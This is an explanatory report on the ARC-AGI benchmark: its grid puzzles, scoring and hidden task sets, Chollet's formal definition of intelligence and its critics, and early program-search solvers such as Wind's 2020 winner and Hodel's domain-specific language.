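# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI): a test of fluid intelligence and the methods tried on it

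## What the puzzles look like and how they are scored

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, known as ARC or ARC-AGI, is a series of three tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a way to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than use knowledge already acquired. The original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice. AI systems did badly on them for about five years, then improved fast, and by December 2026 the best systems solved nearly all of them. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small interactive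 games.

A single puzzle is called a *task*. It contains several demonstration pairs, each an input grid and its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs for which the solver must supply the output. In the invented task below, each number stands for a colour; 0 is black, the background, and 3 is green.

```
Pair 1    input            output
          0 0 0 0 0        3 3 3 0 0
          0 2 0 0 0        3 2 3 0 0
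          0 0 0 0 0        3 3 3 0 0
          0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

Pair 2    input            output
          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0          0 0 3 3
          0 0 0 6          0 0 3 6
          0 0 0 0          0 0 3 3

Pair 3    input            output
          0 0 0 0 0 0 0    3 3 3 0 3 3 3
          0 4 0 0 0 2 0    3 4 3 0 3 2 3
          0 0 0 0 0 0 0    3 3 3 0 3 3 3

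Test      input            output
          8 0 0 0 0        ?
          0 0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 1 0
          0 0 0 0 0
```

In pair 1, the 2 stays where it is and eight green 3s appear around it. The border could always be green, or it could take the next number up from the cell it surrounds. Pair 2 rules out the second possibility, because the 6 also gets a green border. It also shows that the border stops at the edge of the grid. In pair 3, each of the two coloured cells gets its own border. So the rule is to draw a green border around every coloured cell and cut it off at the edge of the grid.

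The test input contains two colours, 8 and 1, that no demonstration pair used, and it has a coloured cell in a corner, which no demonstration pair had either. Most people would hardly notice. They would draw this:

```
          8 3 0 0 0
          3 3 0 0 0
          0 0 3 3 3
          0 0 3 1 3
          0 0 3 3 3
```

### Format and scoring

Real tasks look much the same, but their rules are more varied and their grids are usually larger. The files store each grid as rows of whole numbers, and the colour assigned to each number is arbitrary, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. (ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the benchmark.) A task has two to ten demonstration pairs, typically three, and one to three test inputs, typically one. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colours. Chollet reported that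 grids in the 2019 corpus had a median height of 9 and a median width of 10.

The solver constructs the whole output grid, including its height and width, with no options to choose from. The chance of guessing correctly is therefore negligible. Even a solver who knew that the answer above was 5 by 5 would face 10^25 ways of colouring it.

An answer earns credit only if every cell is right. Under the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system submits exactly two output grids for each test input and earns credit if either one matches. Chollet originally allowed three trials and told the solver after each one whether it was correct. He allowed more than one because a task may be slightly ambiguous and people make slips when they fill in a grid.

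In 2019, a task with several test inputs counted as solved only if the answers to all of them were correct. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives the formula now used for ARC-AGI-2, which calculates the fraction of test inputs answered correctly in each task and averages these fractions over all tasks. A system that gets one of two test inputs right would have scored 0 on that task under the 2019 rule and now scores one half.

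Some teams also track the share of individual cells they get right, which ARC Prize calls pixel correctness. It can help developers see whether a system is getting closer to the correct answer, but it overstates how good weak answers are. Returning the test input above unchanged, which requires no grasp of the rule, would get 14 of the 25 cells (56%) right but receive an official score of zero.

### Public and hidden tasks

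ARC-AGI-1 contains 1,000 tasks in four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Everyone | Developing a system and learning the format |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 100 | ARC Prize and the commercial model services it tests | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | 100 | A small number of trusted people | Final ranking in the contests |

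Chollet's 2019 paper described a single private set of 200 tasks. The semi-private set dates from mid-2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

The hidden sets exist because the test can't measure fluid intelligence if the system or its developers have already seen the tasks. Chollet required that neither know anything about the evaluation tasks beforehand. A programmer who had read the invented task above could add a "draw a border" operation to a system, and the system would then solve the task because of the programmer's insight. Published tasks are also a problem for systems trained on large collections of text, which may contain the answers.

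Commercial models make it harder to keep the tasks secret, because they run on their makers' computers and anyone testing one has to send the tasks there. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but it concedes that some tasks could still leak over time, so it calls the set semi-private. It also compares each system's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can tune a system to the public tasks much more easily, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too.

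A team can gradually fit a program to the hidden tasks without seeing them by submitting many variants and keeping whichever scores best. This was a weakness of ARC-AGI-1 because the same 100 private tasks decided the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2025, the public standings during a contest have shown semi-private scores, and ARC Prize reports the private score once, after the contest closes.

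### Two ways for a machine to answer

Many of the systems tried on ARC use a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a digit. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A program can also turn a grid into text by writing it as rows of digits, as in the example above.

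Training sets the network's weights. Developers run the network over huge amounts of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a smaller, more specialised collection. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on thousands of solved grid puzzles. The model would then give plausible grids a higher probability than before, but it might do worse at something else. In ordinary use, both kinds of training are over before a new task arrives and the weights stay fixed, so the model's only information about that particular task is the text of its demonstration pairs and test input.

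A system can use transduction, which means predicting the test output directly from those pairs without writing down a rule. For the invented task, the language model receives the three demonstration pairs and the test input as digits, then continues the text with 8, 3, 0, 0, 0 and the remaining rows, without having to state the rule "draw a green border around every coloured cell". The method copes well with rules that are hard to put into words, but there is nothing to check the finished grid against, and under exact scoring one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each cell right with a probability of 99%, and errors were independent, it would complete the 5-by-5 grid correctly about 78% of the time, a 9-by-10 grid about 40% of the time, and a 30-by-30 grid about once in 8,500 tries. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect.

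Induction means finding an explicit rule or program that fits the demonstration pairs and then running it on the test input. For the invented task, the program could copy the input and, in the copy, write 3 wherever the input has a 0 with a non-zero cell among its eight neighbours. A language model can write such a program, and so can an older kind of software that tries combinations of ready-made operations. *Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of programs from a specification, which here is the set of demonstration pairs.

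The great advantage of induction is that the system can check its program before answering. It runs the program on the three demonstration inputs, compares the results with the known outputs, and discards the program if any cell differs. But passing this check does not guarantee a correct answer, as Nguyen and Trinh note. Suppose the border program checks for the right and bottom edges of the grid but not the left and top ones. It still reproduces all three demonstration pairs, because none has a coloured cell on the left or top edge. In the test input, however, the 8 is in the top-left corner. In the programming language Python, position −1 in a list means the last item, so instead of crashing, the program wraps around and paints four stray green cells on the far sides of the grid. The answer scores zero, although 21 of its 25 cells are right.

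### Contests and budgets

Chollet held the first contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He then ran ARCathon 2022 and 2023 with Lab42, a Swiss research nonprofit, and ARC Prize 2024 followed, according to ARC Prize's history of the competitions. ARC Prize 2025 ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025. ARC Prize 2026 opened on 25 March and took entries until 2 November, with results due on 4 December. The contests used ARC-AGI-1 through 2024 and ARC-AGI-2 after that, with a separate track for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

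Scores come from two different settings. In the contests, entrants submit their whole system, and Kaggle runs it on a fixed computer without internet access. Entrants therefore can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude, only programs and models they can supply in full. They must also publish their code to be eligible for a prize.

For ARC-AGI-2, each entry runs on a modest computer with four Nvidia L4 graphics cards, each with 24 gigabytes of memory. It has at most twelve hours to answer 240 hidden tasks, half of them semi-private and half private. Nguyen and Trinh put this at about 340 test inputs, which leaves roughly two minutes for each. They calculated that an open model with 27 billion weights could use about 62,000 tokens per test input within these limits, which is enough for one long attempt at each input but not a second of the same length. In 2025, ARC Prize doubled the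 hardware from the year before and valued an entry's computing time at about $50.

ARC Prize tests commercial models outside the contests by sending them the semi-private tasks over the internet. It publishes each score alongside the cost of the run, calculated from the retail price of the tokens. Each run can cost up to $10,000, two hundred times the value of the contest hardware. On the grid puzzles, the model must return a grid directly and cannot search the web or run code. Outside developers may build more elaborate systems on top of commercial models, and ARC Prize verifies a few of these under the same spending limit.

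A percentage on ARC means little without the version, the set of tasks and the budget. The choice of set matters less for ARC-AGI-2 than for ARC-AGI-1, because ARC Prize calibrated the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation, semi-private and private sets to within one percentage point of each other in difficulty. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize accepts differences of up to ten percentage points between the two scores when it verifies a system.

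According to ARC Prize, the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 20% in 2020 to 53% in 2024, and OpenAI's experimental model o3-preview reached 87% outside the contest in December 2024. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 games under the standard test conditions.

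## Chollet's case for measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet built ARC on the claim that skill at a task such as chess, which is good evidence of intelligence in a person, is not good evidence of it in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and whoever can learn chess can learn many other things. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected researchers to learn a lot about thinking from chess, because human players plan, evaluate positions and learn in several ways. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Its makers had learned how to build a chess machine, but the method was of little use for anything except similar board games.

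A developer can make a machine more skilled at a task in two ways without making it more intelligent. One is to supply knowledge, as when a programmer who has read the border puzzle adds a "draw a border" operation. The programmer, not the program, then deserves the credit for solving the puzzle. The other is to supply data. For example, a video-game program could consist of nothing but a large table in which each row pairs a situation with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar row and makes that move. With enough rows it can reach any level of skill at that game, but the table doesn't help it play a different one.

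Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 were close to this table. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, it beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet accepted that a trained system might be intelligent, but argued that its skill doesn't show whether it is.

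A test of how efficiently a system learns has to control for what Chollet calls *priors*, which are what the system knows before it meets a task, and *experience*, which is the information about the task that it receives while learning. The tasks must also be new to both the system and its developers. A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a complete list of positions never encounters an unfamiliar one, so it can't show that it can adapt. Chollet distinguished degrees of novelty, from new photographs for a program that sorts cats from dogs, through unforeseen situations within a broad field (making coffee in a stranger's kitchen), to entirely unfamiliar kinds of task. He aimed ARC at the middle of this range.

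### Core knowledge

No test can remove priors altogether. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, so a method that beats chance on some problems must contain assumptions that suit them. Chollet argued that a test should allow the assumptions people are born with.

Chollet did not think human intelligence was universal. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but they do worse at finding the longest route than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point. He chose human tasks as the scope of his measure because any measure needs some range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can sensibly assess. For a fair comparison on these tasks, people and machines should start with similar knowledge.

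For a list of that knowledge, Chollet turned to the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed from research on early childhood. It has four parts, and ARC draws on all of them:

- **Objects.** People expect a thing to hold together, to continue to exist when something hides it, and to affect other things only by contact. An ARC solver may have to treat connected cells as one shape, or slide a shape until it touches another.
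- **Agents and goals.** People expect some objects to pursue goals, and to do so efficiently. ARC grids are still pictures, but a line that turns at each obstacle on its way to a target is easy to understand as purposeful. Chollet thought this prior useful for ARC, though perhaps not strictly necessary.
- **Small numbers.** People can count, compare, add and subtract small quantities. Those in ARC stay below about ten.
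- **Space.** This part covers distance, direction, and inside and outside. In ARC it also covers symmetry, rotation and changes of size.

ARC excludes language, learned symbols such as arrows, and pictures of real things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a task in written English would handicap a person who knew no English, as well as a machine that had not trained on large amounts of text.

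### The formal definition

Chollet then expressed the argument mathematically, using *algorithmic complexity*. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. If t contains s, this length is close to zero.

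The definition separates a learner from what the learner produces. The learner studies a task and writes a "skill program", which then performs the task without further help. In ARC, the learner is the whole puzzle-solving system, and the skill program is its rule for one puzzle. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, T the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and L₀ the learner before practice begins. At step t of practice, the learner is in state Lₜ and receives the data Dₜ. Chollet's three quantities, in slightly simplified notation, are:

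```
Generalization difficulty   GD = H(S | T, L₀) / H(S)

Priors                      P  = [ H(S) − H(S | L₀) ] / H(S)

Experience                  E  = Σₜ [ H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, Dₜ) ] / H(S)
```

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when both the practice solution and the learner's initial contents are available. In the border puzzle, for example, a program that omits checks for the left and top edges of the grid reproduces all three demonstration pairs but fails on the test input. Generalization difficulty measures those missing checks.

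P is the share of the solution that the learner has at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a memorized encyclopedia adds almost nothing to P unless it shortens the solution to the task. E adds up the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step. A repeated fact counts again only if the learner failed to absorb it before, so a slow learner has a larger E.

Chollet mistakenly describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training-time solution T "explains". His formula gives the fraction that T leaves unexplained, which must be what he intended. He states that a task has zero generalization difficulty if T already solves the test. In that case H(S | T, L₀) is about zero, so the unexplained fraction is also about zero, while the explained fraction would be about 1. He uses the same word for priors, where it is correct because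 that formula subtracts the unexplained part from the whole.

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then:

```
I = average over tasks of:   v × θ × Σ_C [ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

Here v is the value the tester places on the task, and θ is the required level of skill. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to θ, so a learner that reaches θ half the time earns about half the credit. Another version of the formula replaces θ with the highest skill each system can reach.

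Suppose three systems all solve the same puzzle perfectly. For simplicity, set v, θ and p(C) to 1 and let the shortest solution be 100 bits long. Systems A and B each start with 20 bits of it. For both, the practice solution and the initial knowledge together lack 30 bits of the solution. System A absorbs the other 80 bits the first time it sees them. System B has to see much of the material repeatedly, so its experience adds up to 180 bits. System C's developer has written the finished rule into it.

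| System | Skill | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast learner | 100% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| B, slow learner | 100% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| C, built-in answer | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test of skill would give the three systems the same score. Under Chollet's definition, A is twice as intelligent as B on this task, and C shows no intelligence.

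### What ARC measures

ARC cannot calculate any of this because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the length of the shortest program for every string. Chollet instead tried to design a test in which a high score would be difficult to explain by anything other than efficient learning. The hidden tasks are meant to be new to everyone and solvable with core knowledge alone, and each provides only a few demonstration pairs to learn from. People made most of the tasks by hand because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

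The result is a percentage of solved tasks, and A, B and C would all get the same one. This percentage reflects learning efficiency only if the solver started with little relevant knowledge and practice. ARC restricts what a system sees during a task but not what it did beforehand. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take such a test, but the percentage can't show whether a system has such priors.

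Chollet also required that nobody be able to get a good score by generating practice material. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can now do this. They ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on its successful reasoning, and repeat the process until it has covered millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show that anyone mass-produced puzzles for it.

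The definition also leaves out computing power. Chollet mentioned that a measure could include efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but he thought information efficiency was the most useful kind to study at the time. The omission matters in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

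Chollet listed several weaknesses in ARC. He had not measured the generalization difficulty of the tasks, individually or as a set, and hoped to estimate it later from how well people did on each task. The corpus had only 1,000 tasks, some of which probably overlapped in concept, so there might be a shortcut that required no intelligence. He planned public contests partly to find out. He also thought all-or-nothing scoring was too coarse. He would have preferred to let a solver request new examples of a task until it could answer them reliably, and to base the score on how much feedback it needed, which would come much closer to measuring E. Psychologists had also not settled what core knowledge consists of, so ARC might not capture it correctly.

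The most serious weakness Chollet lists is probably that he had not established the test's *validity*. Nobody had shown that a good ARC score predicted success at anything else, and more tasks or finer scoring would not fix that.

### A rival definition: universal intelligence

Chollet's definition has an older rival that uses the same mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, problem or world that a computer could in principle simulate. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards can add up to at most 1. The intelligence of an agent π is:

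```
Υ(π) = Σ_μ  2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
```

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of that environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Neither definition equates narrow skill with intelligence. Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's Υ because it does well at chess but fails in almost every other environment, including very simple ones. Legg and Hutter also warned against giving machines IQ tests, twelve years before Chollet did so for much the same reason. A computer might be only a collection of special routines for the usual types of question, and nearly useless for anything else.

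Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about how much it matters where an ability came from. Legg and Hutter considered a machine that works entirely from a gigantic table of precomputed answers, and replied that they "simply do not care" as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. In Chollet's terms, the table is system C and scores zero. They partly agree, because Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, also depends on how quickly an agent learns from data, but it makes no deduction for what the agent knew at the start.

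If a lookup table covered every possible environment, whether to call it intelligent would be a matter of definition. But a real test can sample only a few environments, and a developer who can guess which ones can prepare the system for them. The tester then needs to know what knowledge and training the system already had before drawing conclusions about how it would do in other environments. This makes Chollet's argument more convincing as a rule for designing tests than as an account of what intelligence is.

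Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about whether to measure intelligence relative to humans. They wanted a scale that favoured no species, and suspected that people might not rank very high on it compared with some learning algorithms. Chollet replied that a human frame of reference is necessary because the value of being able to do one set of tasks rather than another is subjective. Legg and Hutter's scale also involves such choices. They acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on which abstract computer they use to define complexity, and had no elegant solution.

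Another difference is that Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

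Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits an ARC task's demonstration pairs to be reliably correct. For example, a learner might see two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule is that positive numbers are true. If a new point at −0.1 turns out to be true, that rule gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concluded that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information.

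The example proves less than that, since the short rule would have been correct if the new point had been false. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in operation for "all neighbouring cells within the grid", the shortest program for the border puzzle handles every edge correctly. Occam's razor may therefore work quite well on ARC for a solver with the right core knowledge built in.

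### Gurevich's critique

This dependence on language is also the main technical objection in a critique by the logician Yuri Gurevich. Switching programming languages changes algorithmic complexities by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Theorists usually treat this as harmless, but *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), a dialogue with a former student, shows that it can greatly change a ratio. Suppose that one bit of a 100-bit solution remains unexplained, so that GD is 1/100. In a language where every complexity is larger by a million, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task has gone from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest.

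The same change distorts the comparison among the three systems above. P and E depend on differences between complexities, so the extra million cancels out of their numerators, and A still scores twice as high as B. But C, which scored zero, now gets 10,000, against 10,000.3 for A, so it is no longer penalized for having the answer built in.

Gurevich accepts that agreeing on one language with as little built-in information as possible would solve the problem in principle. But nobody could then calculate the values, even roughly, because no computable function stays within a fixed distance of algorithmic complexity for all strings. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem. Legg and Veness (2011) noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

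Gurevich did not conclude that the project had failed. Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and Gurevich thought it could serve as motivation and inspiration without being taken literally. That seems right, since the argument that a system can gain skill from more built-in knowledge or training data needs no mathematics. Gurevich also agreed that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but he doubted that this covers everything people mean by the word.

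The dialogue also reports a harder question from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet gave part of an answer in the 2019 paper, where he wrote that many definitions could be valid and that his was meant to give research a useful direction. To show that the direction is useful, someone would have to find out whether ARC scores predict anything else, and that evidence of validity is missing.

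### How much grid puzzles can show

ARC tests only a small part of what Chollet's definition of intelligence covers, even if that definition is sound. The definition can include any task that people value, whereas ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist entirely of still, coloured grids. Intelligence tests for people usually cover a wider range of abilities. The modern Stanford-Binet test, for example, covers knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory as well as fluid reasoning.

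Different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared ARC with a proposal by 33 authors to assess AI on the full range of human cognitive abilities. Those authors found that the systems they tested were strong where they had plenty of knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories. An ARC puzzle would not reveal that weakness, because a solver doesn't need to remember it afterward. Aguilera Briones argues that such tests measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of the same one.

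One reasonable defence of narrow puzzles is that ARC resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices. That test, in which people complete patterns of simple shapes, is among the best single indicators of general intelligence in humans. Chollet relied on this kind of evidence in 2019, noting that intelligence test results predict how well people do at cognitive tasks in general. He suggested that a machine with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations.

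But this inference repeats the one made earlier about chess. Pattern puzzles predict other abilities in people because people solve them with abilities they also use elsewhere, but a machine may solve them in some other way. Chollet acknowledged this risk, calling his prediction "highly speculative" and comparing it to Newell's disappointed hopes for chess.

Chollet has since made a more modest claim for ARC-AGI-1. In January 2025, a few weeks after o3-preview's high score on the test, he called it the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that failing it indicates an almost complete inability to cope with unfamiliar problems, while passing it shows that a system has some fluid intelligence but "says rather little" about how much. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports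 the same view in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI): solving ARC is a necessary step towards AGI but does not amount to it.

The claim that solving ARC is necessary for AGI is fairly secure, because it nearly follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People pick up these puzzles easily, so a system that can't is not general in that sense. It might still be intelligent in some other sense, or lack only the core knowledge that the puzzles assume. The claim that solving ARC is not sufficient for AGI is clearly more modest than Chollet's 2019 expectation that a human-level solver would have a scope close to that of human thought.

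ARC Prize makes a stronger claim than Chollet, its co-founder, when it calls ARC-AGI the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it states a more defensible aim for the series, which is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and accepts that it will need new tests as machines improve.

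## Searching through combinations of hand-written operations

In his 2019 paper, Chollet sketched how a program might solve ARC. A programmer would write a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of problem. Its operations would reflect how people think about the grids, such as rotating the grid, filling in a closed shape or picking out the largest object. A computer would then search for a combination of operations that fits the demonstration pairs. This kind of induction needs no neural network and no training data. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) reports that most of the early systems that had any success on ARC used it. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as "icecuber", won the 2020 Kaggle contest with one such program.

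### How the 2020 winner worked

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes Wind's program in detail. The program's language has 42 functions, or 142 if each variant is counted separately. For example, "erase a colour" has ten variants, one for each colour. Every function takes one grid and returns one grid.

The program first puts the task's colours into a standard form and guesses the size of the output grid. Then it applies each of the 142 variants to all the task's input grids, including the test input. Each application produces a *piece*, a set with one new grid for every input. The program then applies the variants to these pieces, and repeats this until it has tried combinations of up to four functions.

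Many combinations produce the same result. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice, for instance, gives back the original. When the program produces a piece it already has, it links to the existing one instead of building on the duplicate. Four of the 142 variants can be put in a row in about 407 million ways, but the program ends up with at most ten million pieces.

The program then compares every piece with the demonstration outputs. If a piece matches them all, its grid for the test input is already a candidate answer.

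Often nothing matches, because a function that takes only one grid can't combine two. The border puzzle from the start of this report shows the problem. Wind's language has an operation that returns only the border of the objects, in blue (colour 1), and another operation can recolour it green. But the coloured cells in the middle are then gone. The program needs to put the original grid back on top:

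```
Test input      Border only     Recoloured      Input placed on top
8 0 0 0 0       0 1 0 0 0       0 3 0 0 0       8 3 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0       1 1 0 0 0       3 3 0 0 0       3 3 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0       0 0 1 1 1       0 0 3 3 3       0 0 3 3 3
0 0 0 1 0       0 0 1 0 1       0 0 3 0 3       0 0 3 1 3
0 0 0 0 0       0 0 1 1 1       0 0 3 3 3       0 0 3 3 3
```

Wind wrote a "greedy stacker" for such cases. It takes a random selection of the demonstration pairs and picks the piece that best matches their outputs. Then it looks for another piece that matches the cells not yet matched, and lays the pieces over each other, treating black as transparent. In the border puzzle, the green border matches most of the coloured cells, and the original input matches the rest.

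Stacking pieces after the search takes much less computation than including two-grid functions in the search. Ten million pieces form about 50 trillion pairs, and a search that tried them all would never reach the next step. The stacker considers only pieces that help with the cells still missing.

Finally, the program ranks its candidates by how well they fit the demonstration pairs and by a rough measure of complexity, with simpler ones first. It submits the top three, the number of guesses the 2020 rules allowed.

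Wind's program scored 20.6% on the private set. The runner-up, which added a step to prepare the grids before running a similar search, solved 19 of the 100 tasks. Wind's program did much better when Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran it on the public tasks, solving 209 of the 400 training tasks (52%) and 160 of the 400 evaluation tasks (40%).

Part of the gap probably comes from how Wind chose the operations. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that Wind solved 100 of the harder public tasks by hand and built the language from those solutions. If all 100 were evaluation tasks and the program solved every one, it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20%, the same as its private score. The program may well have missed some of those 100, so this is only a rough check, but it is consistent with Chollet's concern about programmers who have read the puzzles.

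### The combinatorial explosion

Wind's program stopped at four functions because the number of combinations grows quickly. A language with 100 operations has 100 programs of length one, 10,000 of length two, and 100 times as many for each further step. The table shows how long trying them all would take at a million programs per second.

| Length of program | Number of programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
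| 2 | 10^4 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10^8 | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10^12 | 12 days |
| 8 | 10^16 | 317 years |

The 2024 contest allowed 12 hours for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes each. At this speed, a search could try every combination of four operations in that time, but combinations of five would take nearly three hours. A computer 100 times faster could search combinations only one operation longer.

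How hard a puzzle is to solve by search therefore depends on how long its program is in the chosen language, and can differ a lot from how hard it is for people. Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, points out that people have most trouble with tasks based on logic or symmetry, which are the easiest for these search programs, since a rotation, for example, is a single operation.

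The obvious remedy is to add more operations, so that the language can express more rules and more of them have short programs. Going from 100 operations to 101 increases the number of four-step programs by only about 4%. If the new operation combines two old ones, programs that use it become a step shorter and roughly 100 times faster to find, so specialized operations such as "draw a border" are worth having. But the 4% increase slows the search on every puzzle, including those that don't need the new operation. Doubling the language to 200 operations would multiply the number of four-step programs by 16 and the number of six-step programs by 64, making any rule that doesn't use the additions harder to find.

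The additions also count as priors, so they make a system less intelligent by Chollet's measure, as Ferré notes.

Making the language completely general doesn't help either. Python can express every ARC rule, but almost all Python programs do nothing sensible with a grid, so a blind search would run out of time. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee add that such a search would tend to find programs that just store the demonstration outputs and return them. These programs fit the demonstration pairs perfectly but are useless on the test input.

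### Hodel's language

Michael Hodel wrote the best-known language for ARC. It was meant to be expressive enough for any task with only a few general operations, according to its documentation, which mdda (2024) published in adapted form as *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) counts 160 operations in the language. Some find objects, recolour them or measure the distance between them. Others work on operations themselves, for example by chaining two of them into one. The operations also have types, so a search can skip any program that would rotate a number or count a colour.

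Hodel hand-wrote programs in this language that solve all 400 training tasks. A few general operations can therefore cover a wide range of ARC rules, but a person found these programs, so the result doesn't show whether a computer could. *NSA* (2025), which counts 165 operations, warns that many of the programs are so long that machine-learning models may not be able to produce them. With 160 operations, there are about 10^22 possible ten-step sequences, before excluding those with mismatched types.

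Hodel worked only from the training tasks, so the evaluation tasks are a fairer test of Hodel's language than of Wind's. *CodeIt* (2024), which describes training a model to write programs in Hodel's language, gives this as the reason it could test on the evaluation tasks, but notes that the language may therefore be unable to express some of them.

Later work also found that good coverage is hard to get by hand. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) first tried two languages, one that worked on cells and whole grids and another that arranged objects in a tree. Neither covered enough of the training tasks. An AI model then extracted the main ideas from 1,000 training tasks, and a coding assistant wrote operations for the ideas that occurred in at least three. The final language has 91 functions, about half of which deal with objects and the relations between them.

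### Searching fewer programs

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) argues that people consciously examine only a few rules, rather than millions, because they intuitively reject the rest first. Several groups tried to give search programs a similar way to reject most rules early.

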